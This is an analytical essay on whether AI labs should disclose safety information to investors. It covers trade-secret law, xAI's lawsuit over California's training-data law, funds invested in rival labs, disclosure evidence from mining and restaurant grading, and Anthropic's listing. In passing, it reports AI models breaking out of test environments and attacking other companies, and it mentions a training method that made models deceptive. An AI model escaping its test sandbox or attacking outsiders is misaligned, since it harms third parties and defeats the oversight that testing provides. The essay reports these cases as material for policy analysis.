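Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information, including methods, processes and code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. Until Congress changed the wording in 2016, the second condition referred to what "the public" knew. Now a test that every lab already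 uses is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

A failed experiment can also qualify as a trade secret, because a rival that knows about it can avoid repeating it. If a lab found that a certain training method made its models deceptive, it could claim the finding as a secret, even though other labs might need it to avoid the same mistake.

Trade secret law protects owners against theft, bribery and broken promises of secrecy, but not against rivals who work out the secret for themselves. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide safety data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right, even if the information is still useful to the owner.

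A fund that has signed the usual investors' rights agreement has a duty of confidentiality, so a lab can show it a test report without losing trade-secret protection. Trade-secret law is therefore a good reason not to publish the report, but a weak reason to withhold it from a major investor.

### Which safety information is sensitive

| Information | Who could misuse it | What a lab could still tell investors |
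| --- | --- | --- |
| Test methods | Rivals could copy them, and developers could train models to pass | Which danger the test covers and who designed it |
| Training details | Rivals could copy them | Whether staff looked for harmful effects of the training |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Attackers, until somebody fixes them | How many there were and how long the repairs took, once they are complete |
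| Dangerous-capability findings | Attackers could learn what to ask for, and thieves which model to steal | Whether the result crossed a threshold in the lab's framework |
| Whether a test took place, when, and who ran it | Almost nobody once the model is out | All of it |
| Whether a launch went ahead over objections | Critics and people suing the lab, but hardly a rival or an attacker | All of it, without the objectors' names |

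Suppose a lab wrote: "Outside biologists tested the model in March, and it crossed our threshold. The safety team recommended a delay, and the chief executive approved the release in April with an extra filter." The statement would tell an investor a lot about how the lab makes decisions and would not help anyone build a weapon.

Even such a statement can be sensitive for a while. Before a launch, rivals may infer from the date of a test that a new model is coming, and in a small team, colleagues may guess who objected. A lab can deal with the first problem by waiting until the launch to publish the statement, and with the second by reporting objections in groups, for example once a year.

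### The case for secrecy

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed to block California's training-data law, AB 2013, presents labs' commercial argument at length. xAI argues that companies will not spend heavily on new methods if they cannot keep them, and that a model is only as good as the data behind it. It says that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" because consumers care about how a model performs, while rivals have the skill and motivation to use the technical details. xAI's complaint, quoted in SoylentNews' *Musk can't convince judge public doesn't care*, predicted that if OpenAI discovered an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

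The trade-secret argument against disclosure is stronger for training methods than for safety methods. If rivals copy a lab's better safety test, the public gains, and the "race to the top" that Anthropic's chief executive hoped for depends on that kind of copying. But a published test can stop working, because once its questions are in a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has seen them before.

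Labs also cannot count on the courts to remedy a leak. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a California federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. A lab that suspected one of its investors of leaking a secret might find that just as hard to prove, so a signed promise of confidentiality is less reassuring.

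Labs also have a security reason to withhold information, which would apply even if they had no competitors. If a report lists the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, readers can use those prompts until the lab fixes the weakness, and some weaknesses have no quick fix. Labs cannot take back a detail after publishing it, so caution is reasonable when they are unsure whether it is dangerous.

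Labs may also withhold reports to preserve attorney-client privilege. If a lab shows an outsider a privileged report, US courts generally treat the lab as having given up the privilege, even if the outsider has promised confidentiality. A confidentiality agreement that protects a trade secret may therefore not protect a lawyers' report on a break-in, although the lab can still tell a fund what happened.

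### Funds that back several labs

Sharing secrets with an investor is riskier for a lab if the investor also owns part of a rival. At least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook tally in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). That is about two in five of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and a third of Anthropic's 300, although the count includes some who bought indirectly. Venture firms used to consider it a conflict of interest to back direct competitors. When Sound Ventures, already an OpenAI investor, wanted to back Anthropic in 2023, it asked the chief executives of both companies for permission.

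The Information reported that OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round of 2024 not to back Anthropic, xAI and two other companies, but the request was not contractually binding. Altman has denied threatening to bar investors from later rounds, and acknowledges only that OpenAI limits confidential information for those with non-passive investments in rivals. At least a dozen of OpenAI's direct investors joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, according to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article. They included funds affiliated with BlackRock, even though a senior BlackRock executive, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board. An investor told TechCrunch that nobody sees harm in dual investments any more, as long as the firm has no board seat.

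Confidentiality agreements only partly solve this problem. A partner who learns that one lab's next model has failed a safety test can keep the result confidential, but will still know about it when advising another lab on when to launch.

Passing information between labs could also cause antitrust trouble. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to limit what they sell, and evidence that a shared investor carried each lab's plans to the other could help prove such an agreement. If a fund tells lab B that lab A is delaying a model for safety reasons, lab B might decide that it can delay too, which could be good for the public but might look to a regulator like an agreement to hold back products. Or lab B might hurry to take lab A's customers. Launch dates, prices and computing plans are the riskiest things for a fund to pass on. Whether a lab ran a test last year is much less useful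 to a competitor, so a fund can ask about it with less risk.

A lab could also give its most sensitive briefings only to investors with no stake in a rival lab. According to NDTV's *OpenAI or Anthropic*, these include Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital at OpenAI, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst at Anthropic. But those investors cannot compare what they hear with what another lab tells its investors.

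### When secrecy hides bad practice

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, written by a legal fellow, argues that companies that build AI systems should not also decide what the public gets to know about them. Two past cases support this view, since secrecy mainly protected the companies from criticism. OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from revealing that the agreements existed, although that knowledge would not have helped a rival build anything. Google kept quiet about the Google+ bug after fixing it, when attackers could no longer use it.

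Courts can test whether a claim of secrecy is justified. xAI sued over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a short summary of its training data the next day. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI argued that the law took its property without compensation, forced it to speak and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

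Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It had not claimed that its datasets were unique or much larger or smaller than its rivals', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

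Investors can apply the same standard by asking a lab which rival or attacker could use the information, and how. A general appeal to the industry's need for secrecy doesn't answer that question. If a lab can't answer publicly without revealing a real secret, it can answer under a confidentiality agreement.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013 without suing, so xAI would have to explain why its situation is different. Their compliance is only limited evidence that disclosure is harmless, because OpenAI's summary consisted of high-level descriptions. The law may require so little that a lab can comply without revealing anything a rival would want. xAI's conduct suggests that safety frameworks are less sensitive than training data. It published its own framework the day after suing, and its motion challenged only AB 2013.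 SB 53, which requires frameworks, also lets labs redact trade secrets.

xAI has appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to the legal reporter Dorothy Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, checked). Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a win for xAI could undo other transparency laws too.

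The *Monsanto* case suggests that disclosure laws are easier to defend when they apply only to future tests. From October 1972 to September 1978, the US government promised to keep trade secrets in pesticide data confidential, so the Court held that publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking of property that required compensation. After that, companies knew the law let the government publish much of their safety data, so a company that submitted data anyway could not claim a taking. AB 2013 covers models released as early as 2022, before the law existed, so xAI has a better argument about old models than a lab would have about next year's safety tests. AI labs could reply that the Court relied partly on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation.

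Redactions in labs' safety documents rarely reach a court. Trade secrecy and security are plausible reasons for Anthropic to redact training methods and partner organisations from its Risk Reports, but readers cannot check whether the redactions also hide something embarrassing. Someone who has read both versions could tell them whether the missing passages would change the report's conclusions. Anthropic's outside reviewers could do this if their terms let them publish it.

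### Ways to share less than everything

| Method | What an investor learns | Whom the investor must trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality agreement | Whatever the lab agrees to show, possibly whole reports | The lab, to include the bad results |
| Tiered access | Large investors or approved experts see more, and everyone else gets a summary | Whoever decides what goes in each tier, and the experts |
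| Auditor who publishes only a conclusion | An opinion on particular questions | The auditor, and whoever chose the questions |
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Almost nothing unless the regulator acts | Officials, to read the filing and respond |
| Redacted exhibits in securities filings | That a contract exists, who signed it and most of its terms | The lab's lawyers, who decide what is immaterial, and SEC staff, who can ask to see the rest |

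An investor can get the most detail under a confidentiality agreement, but only if the investor is important enough for the lab to negotiate with. Other shareholders learn nothing from the agreement.

Tiered access suits funds with stakes in several labs. In mergers between competitors, companies often use a "clean team" of outside lawyers and specialists, who read sensitive files and give the buyer's managers only a filtered account. A fund could pay a specialist to read a lab's test report and answer agreed questions, such as whether the tests were thorough and whether management followed the advice it received. The fund's partners would never see the methods or launch dates, so those details could not influence their advice to a rival lab. The partners would have to trust the specialist's judgement, but few of them could assess the report themselves.

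An independent auditor's published conclusion reaches every shareholder at once, but its usefulness depends on how specific it is. An investor learns little from "The lab's procedures were adequate" and much more from "The lab ran all 20 tests on its list, two crossed a threshold, and management released the model against its safety team's advice," which reveals no more secrets. The lab's lawyers may resist the second wording because it could help somebody sue, but that is a commercial reason, not a security one.

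Confidential filing gives investors the least information, unless they can learn something from the regulator's decisions. In *Monsanto*, the lower court seemed to think that the public could get all the assurance it needed from the government's decision to register a pesticide. That decision could also reassure investors in the pesticide's maker. California's Office of Emergency Services does not approve AI models, so its silence about a lab does not show that it has read the lab's reports and found them satisfactory.

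A promise of confidentiality may also be hard to withdraw. If California later wanted to publish incident reports that labs had filed under SB 53, the labs could cite *Monsanto* and demand compensation for any trade secrets in them. Legislators who might want to publish the reports one day would do better to say so before labs file them, for instance by announcing that each report will become public after two years, with dangerous details removed.

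Redacted exhibits already work for commercial contracts. Anthropic's contracts are partly redacted, but investors can still see who its partners are and how the deals work. A lab could also file its contract with a testing firm, redacting the price and the technical methods but leaving the clause on publication visible. Investors would then know whether the testers may report what they find without the lab's permission.

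## Whether capital would reward safety it could see

Giving investors more evidence about safety would change how labs behave only if investors then paid more for careful labs, or if managers expected them to. No AI lab publishes a safety record that investors can easily compare with a rival's, so the closest evidence on how investors would respond comes from other industries where governments made companies publish such records.

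### Mines

Congress changed securities law in response to a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia that killed 29 miners in April 2010. A company that reports to the SEC and operates a US mine must now list certain safety violations, penalties and deaths in its regular financial reports, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). When inspectors issue an imminent danger order, the company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days.

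The mining regulator already published these records on its website, so Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could measure the effect of adding public information to financial reports. They compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, using records from 2002 to 2013. After the rule took effect, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the reporting mines relative to the others. Coal mines also produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. These figures come from the study's working paper; a journal published the study in 2017.

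The fall in injuries suggests that the mines really did become safer. If inspectors had gone easier on mines once they knew that investors would read about them, they would probably have recorded more minor violations, which owners do not have to report, in place of severe ones. Christensen and colleagues found no rise in minor violations.

Investors reacted, though not by much. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% when a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, and mutual funds cut their holdings in those quarters. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut theirs most. For a company worth $10 billion, a 0.41% fall is $41 million, more than a quarter of the $152 million in fines that the regulator imposed on the whole industry in 2011.

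The quality of the data helped. Government inspectors produced it, visiting surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times. Unlike most SEC rules, this one has no materiality threshold, so owners could not omit a severe violation by calling it immaterial. The reports also combined the records of all of a company's mines, which outsiders had struggled to do because the regulator's website often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name.

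Managers may also have felt ashamed when their own reports listed the violations. If so, a published record could change a lab's conduct more than the fall in its share price alone would. The earlier example of selling a lab leaves this effect out because its founders responded only to money.

### Restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to require restaurants to post the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in their windows. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

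Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection scores with sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B.

Their most famous finding, that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, does not hold up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and that cases were already falling. It also applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced cards and found nearly the same "effect".

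Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern without any such spillover.

Without the health result, the higher scores are harder to interpret, because inspectors may have become more lenient once a bad grade cost a restaurant money. The Transparency Policy Project reports that researchers found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. In New York City, however, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses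 in New York City* (2018). Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers respond to a simple grade still stands.

Some cities in Los Angeles County took months to make displaying the cards compulsory. Until then, restaurants there could choose whether to display the card they received, and their hygiene scores improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. This fits Grossman's argument that good sellers will disclose their quality if they can prove it. It is not a clean test, because the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon. But it suggests that a standard form, filled in by an outsider, might achieve much of what a legal duty to publish would.

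### Cyberattacks

The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks is the precedent for the AI incident rule that Strauss and colleagues want. It requires companies to report material attacks under a special item on Form 8-K. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies*, the four-day deadline for reporting starts only when the company decides that an attack is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay".

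*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examines 54 of these reports from 36 companies. Between the day before the filing and five trading days after it, the companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07%. Shares of companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while those of larger companies rose by 0.43%. Block did not subtract market-wide movements, which matters in a sample this small. Three companies filed three reports each, and if some of those were updates on the same attack, the sample covers fewer than 54 attacks.

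The result for large companies is the relevant one for AI labs. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* also describes research that found only minimal losses. Investors may already have read about the biggest attacks in the press, or judged that a large company could absorb the damage.

Many companies also avoid the special item. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label almost 293,000 filings from January 2022 to June 2026. The model found 309 that reported cyber incidents, only 48 of them under the special item. Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds of such filings have gone under other headings, mostly a catch-all for "other events". The labels are imperfect, since Block had already counted 54 reports under the special item by November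 2025. But the pattern is plausible, because a company that uses the catch-all can tell investors about an attack without conceding that it was material, a choice mine owners don't have.

Investors seem to price the general level of cyber risk. Celeny (2024), in *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns*, scored companies' filings by comparing their text with a catalogue of hacking techniques. Shares in companies with higher scores earned higher returns, which implies investors had demanded a lower price for them. A lab's cost of capital might therefore depend more on the risk described in its annual report than on any one incident.

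### What AI labs do not have

| | Mines | Restaurants | Cyberattacks | AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who produces the record | Government inspectors | County inspectors | The company | Mostly the lab |
| What a reader can count | Citations and injuries, per hour of inspection or work | A score from each inspection | Attacks the company considers material | Incidents the lab finds and chooses to disclose |
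| Standard form | The same headings in every report | One card | One item on a form, which many companies avoid | None |
| Who can respond | Investors and embarrassed managers | Diners, who can eat elsewhere | Investors | Investors, and customers who can afford to switch |
| Best evidence of an effect | Injuries down 13% | Revenue 5% higher for an A than a B | Small companies' shares down 7.49%, larger ones' roughly unchanged | None yet |

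The biggest gap is in the first row. Self-reported incident counts favor the labs that search least for incidents, whereas a mine owner cannot reduce its citations by not inspecting its own tunnels.

Labs could supply something like the second row. Anthropic reported both its break-ins and the number of test runs it had searched. Investors could compare its break-in rate with one from Google or OpenAI if the labs agreed on what a test run is and what counts as leaving the test environment. An SEC rule could set those definitions. If, like the mining rule, it had no materiality threshold, Google would have had to report the Gemini break-ins even if they were too small to matter to Alphabet.

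Counting is less useful for predicting disasters. Even in mining, where injuries are frequent enough to study, researchers disagree about how closely compliance with safety rules tracks actual safety. Nobody knows whether labs with more break-ins in tests are more likely to cause a catastrophe. A regulator would have to choose what to count without knowing this, and labs would then work to improve whatever it chose. Leslie made a similar point in 2005, when he told Stanford Graduate School of Business that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal for them.

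The mining study is also encouraging because the information was already public. Much of what investors would like to compare across labs is in system cards, blog posts and state filings that few shareholders read. Putting a summary in each lab's annual report, under the same headings and signed by senior managers, might change behaviour without revealing anything new.

### What investors asked of Anthropic

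When Lauricella asked about models going rogue, PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes said he wanted Anthropic to disclose its safety incidents. At the end of the interview, Lauricella asked what he would look for in the filing. Rolfes wanted to know how Anthropic treated the revenue it shares with cloud companies, how many people used and paid for Claude, and what it cost to serve them. "At the end of the day, I care about gross margin," he said. When he described what would justify the company's price, he also talked about revenue, margins, customer retention and cash flow.

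Malik Ahmed Khan of Morningstar, a research firm, put the shares' fair value at $92. In comments reported by The National, he warned investors on the day of the listing about the need for rapid growth, the cost of developing and running models, and uncertainty about competition, but not about safety.

Both analysts may still think safety affects Anthropic's value. A serious accident would reduce the company's growth and raise its costs, so their forecasts may already include that risk. But neither analyst treated safety practice as a separate item, so an investor relying on their work would have no figure to adjust when new evidence about safety arrived.

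In June, Axios suggested that some investors could discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose duty to weigh the public's interests might cost shareholders money. Axios also expected most institutions to hold shares in all the big AI companies. A fund that does so has little reason to pay for research on which lab is most careful, but a strong reason to want all of them to be careful, since one lab's disaster could lower the value of everything the fund owns.

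Shareholders in listed companies can also ask for information by proposing a resolution. At Apple's annual meeting in 2024, more than a third of the votes supported a request for a report on how the company used AI, though the request was not about dangerous abilities. People who bought Anthropic stock in the November offering may have to wait before they can propose a resolution. The SEC rules in force in 2025 required a shareholder to have held at least $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Anthropic's founders could then vote the resolution down.

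### Why the offer price does not settle it

Anthropic published its warnings on 26 October and set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. Strong demand led the company to sell about 980 million shares instead of 825 million, at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal. The first trade, at $111.50, was 34% higher. SpaceX's first trade, in June, was 11% above its offer price.

The price is not evidence that investors ignored the 93 pages of risks, or that they rewarded the company for being frank about them.

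In early October, people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. The safety warnings may not explain the $500 billion difference. Between the two valuations, Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and the first day's trading then pushed its value back to around $2 trillion.

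The effect of safety on the share price is also probably small compared with analysts' disagreement about everything else. Their early estimates ranged from Morningstar's $92 to Melius Research's two-year target of $155. Discounted at 10% a year, that target is worth about $128 today, $36 more than Morningstar's figure. If investors valued Anthropic's safety practice at 5% of the offer price, that would be about $4 a share.

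Opposing effects could also cancel out, which would look the same as buyers being indifferent to safety. Some buyers may have paid more because they thought business customers would trust a careful lab, and others may have paid less because they expected a careful lab to delay its models.

Anthropic and its banks set the $83 price, and buyers on the open market were soon paying $28.50 more, so even that price didn't quite reflect what investors thought the shares were worth. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares, so it received about $27 billion less than it would have at the opening price. Any discount for poor safety information would be impossible to separate from the rest of that shortfall.

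A cleaner test would compare two labs that differed only in safety, but no such pair exists. SpaceX's share price also reflects its rocket business, and Alphabet's reflects its advertising business. An analyst could instead measure how a lab's shares move each time it discloses an incident, as the mining study did for mine owners. Suppose Anthropic's shares usually move by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, and an incident lowers them by 0.41%, as an imminent danger order did for mine owners. The analyst would need about 200 incidents to distinguish the effect from chance.

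### Who could act on bad news

If an annual report showed that Anthropic's safety had deteriorated, public shareholders could not vote out the people responsible. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a company they own together, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors.

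Delaware law lets shareholders who hold at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million worth of its shares if that is less, sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other people's interests. At the offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many funds would qualify. But the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved. A published safety record might help shareholders show that a decision was uninformed.

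Otherwise, shareholders influence Anthropic mainly through the price at which it can raise money. That influence is weak now because Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of the November sales would cover the purchases and leases due in the next year more than three times over, even without any revenue. Investors will matter more later, since the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases in total.

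Even then, the financial pressure may be modest. Suppose Anthropic wanted to raise $50 billion and bad safety news had lowered its share price by 10%. It would have to sell shares that were previously worth $55.6 billion, which would cost its existing owners $5.6 billion, or about a third of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying an important model for a few months could cost as much, so managers who thought only about money might accept the lower share price and release the model.

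A lower share price would also hurt employees, who receive part of their pay in shares and can leave for a rival. Giving them safety information may be more effective than giving it to outside shareholders, though people paid in shares are likely to favour risk, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter on "amoral drift".

Amodei said the listing had strengthened the company's finances and so "strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to Hindustan Times. He has a point, since a lab with several years' money can afford to delay a model even when impatient investors want it released. But the same money would let careless managers ignore investors who wanted more caution.

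OpenAI is more exposed to investors' opinions because it is still trying to raise money and has already had to lower its target. Its investors cannot choose its directors either, since the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints them. But investors can still require safety evidence before putting in new money. Axios thought Anthropic's public benefit status mattered more than OpenAI's foundation. This is debatable now that OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation and its foundation can appoint directors, much as Anthropic's trust can.

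At SpaceX, Elon Musk controls most of the votes through shares with extra votes, and no outside trust elects directors. Investors who dislike xAI's safety record cannot sell xAI without selling the rocket business. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its listing, so xAI may be the lab whose safety practice has the least effect on its cost of capital.

Index funds further weaken the link between information and price. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. If it joins, funds that track the index will have to buy its shares regardless of its safety record and will not be able to sell them all after an accident.

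### Harm that falls on other people

Those who doubt that information is the main obstacle also argue that investors have no financial reason to care about harm to strangers. In the example of selling a lab, taking care stopped being profitable once outsiders bore most of the damage, even though investors could see everything.

The mining study is the best evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Injuries fell after mine owners had to tell shareholders about safety, even though the miners were the ones getting hurt. This is partly because the law had already made violations expensive through fines and closures. It may also be partly because some investors do not want to profit from dangerous mines, since socially responsible funds sold the most. Nobody fines AI labs for most of the equivalent failures, and a few principled funds would have a small effect on a company worth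 over $1 trillion.

**Liability** could do some of what the mining fines did, but only if victims know that somebody has harmed them. The victims of Claude's break-ins whom Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Disclosing an incident therefore informs investors of its cost and can also create that cost, by telling victims whom to sue. This gives labs a reason to resist disclosure and the public a reason to want it, even if investors never read it.

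Insurers could be better monitors than shareholders, since they pay for accidents directly and can insist on an inspection before offering cover. A higher premium would turn a lab's risks into a cost that shareholders could see every year. But insurers set premiums from records of past losses, which hardly exist for advanced AI, and they cap payouts. Insurance is therefore more promising for frequent, moderate harm, such as data breaches, than for catastrophes.

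Customers may be the most powerful of the three for ordinary failures. If business customers responded to a safety grade as diners did, a 5% difference in revenue would be worth about $3.4 billion a year to Anthropic at its current sales rate. But a diner avoids a dirty restaurant to protect her own health, while a bank choosing an AI model cares mainly about its own data. If the model attacked another company during a test, that would matter to the bank only as a sign of what might happen to the bank itself.

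Customers also have to be able to leave. Rolfes told Lauricella that Anthropic needed to become so integrated into its clients' businesses that switching would be almost impossible. Such integration makes revenue more secure for investors, but it leaves customers less able to act if they learn of a safety problem. It would therefore weaken one of the checks that could make investors care about safety.

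Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion, could in principle pay for $1 trillion in damage, a thousand times the level at which California starts to call a risk catastrophic. Its shareholders therefore have much more to lose from a lawsuit than the owners of a small lab that trained an equally dangerous model. But they would bear that loss only if courts held the company responsible, which is largely untested for harm that an AI model causes on its own.
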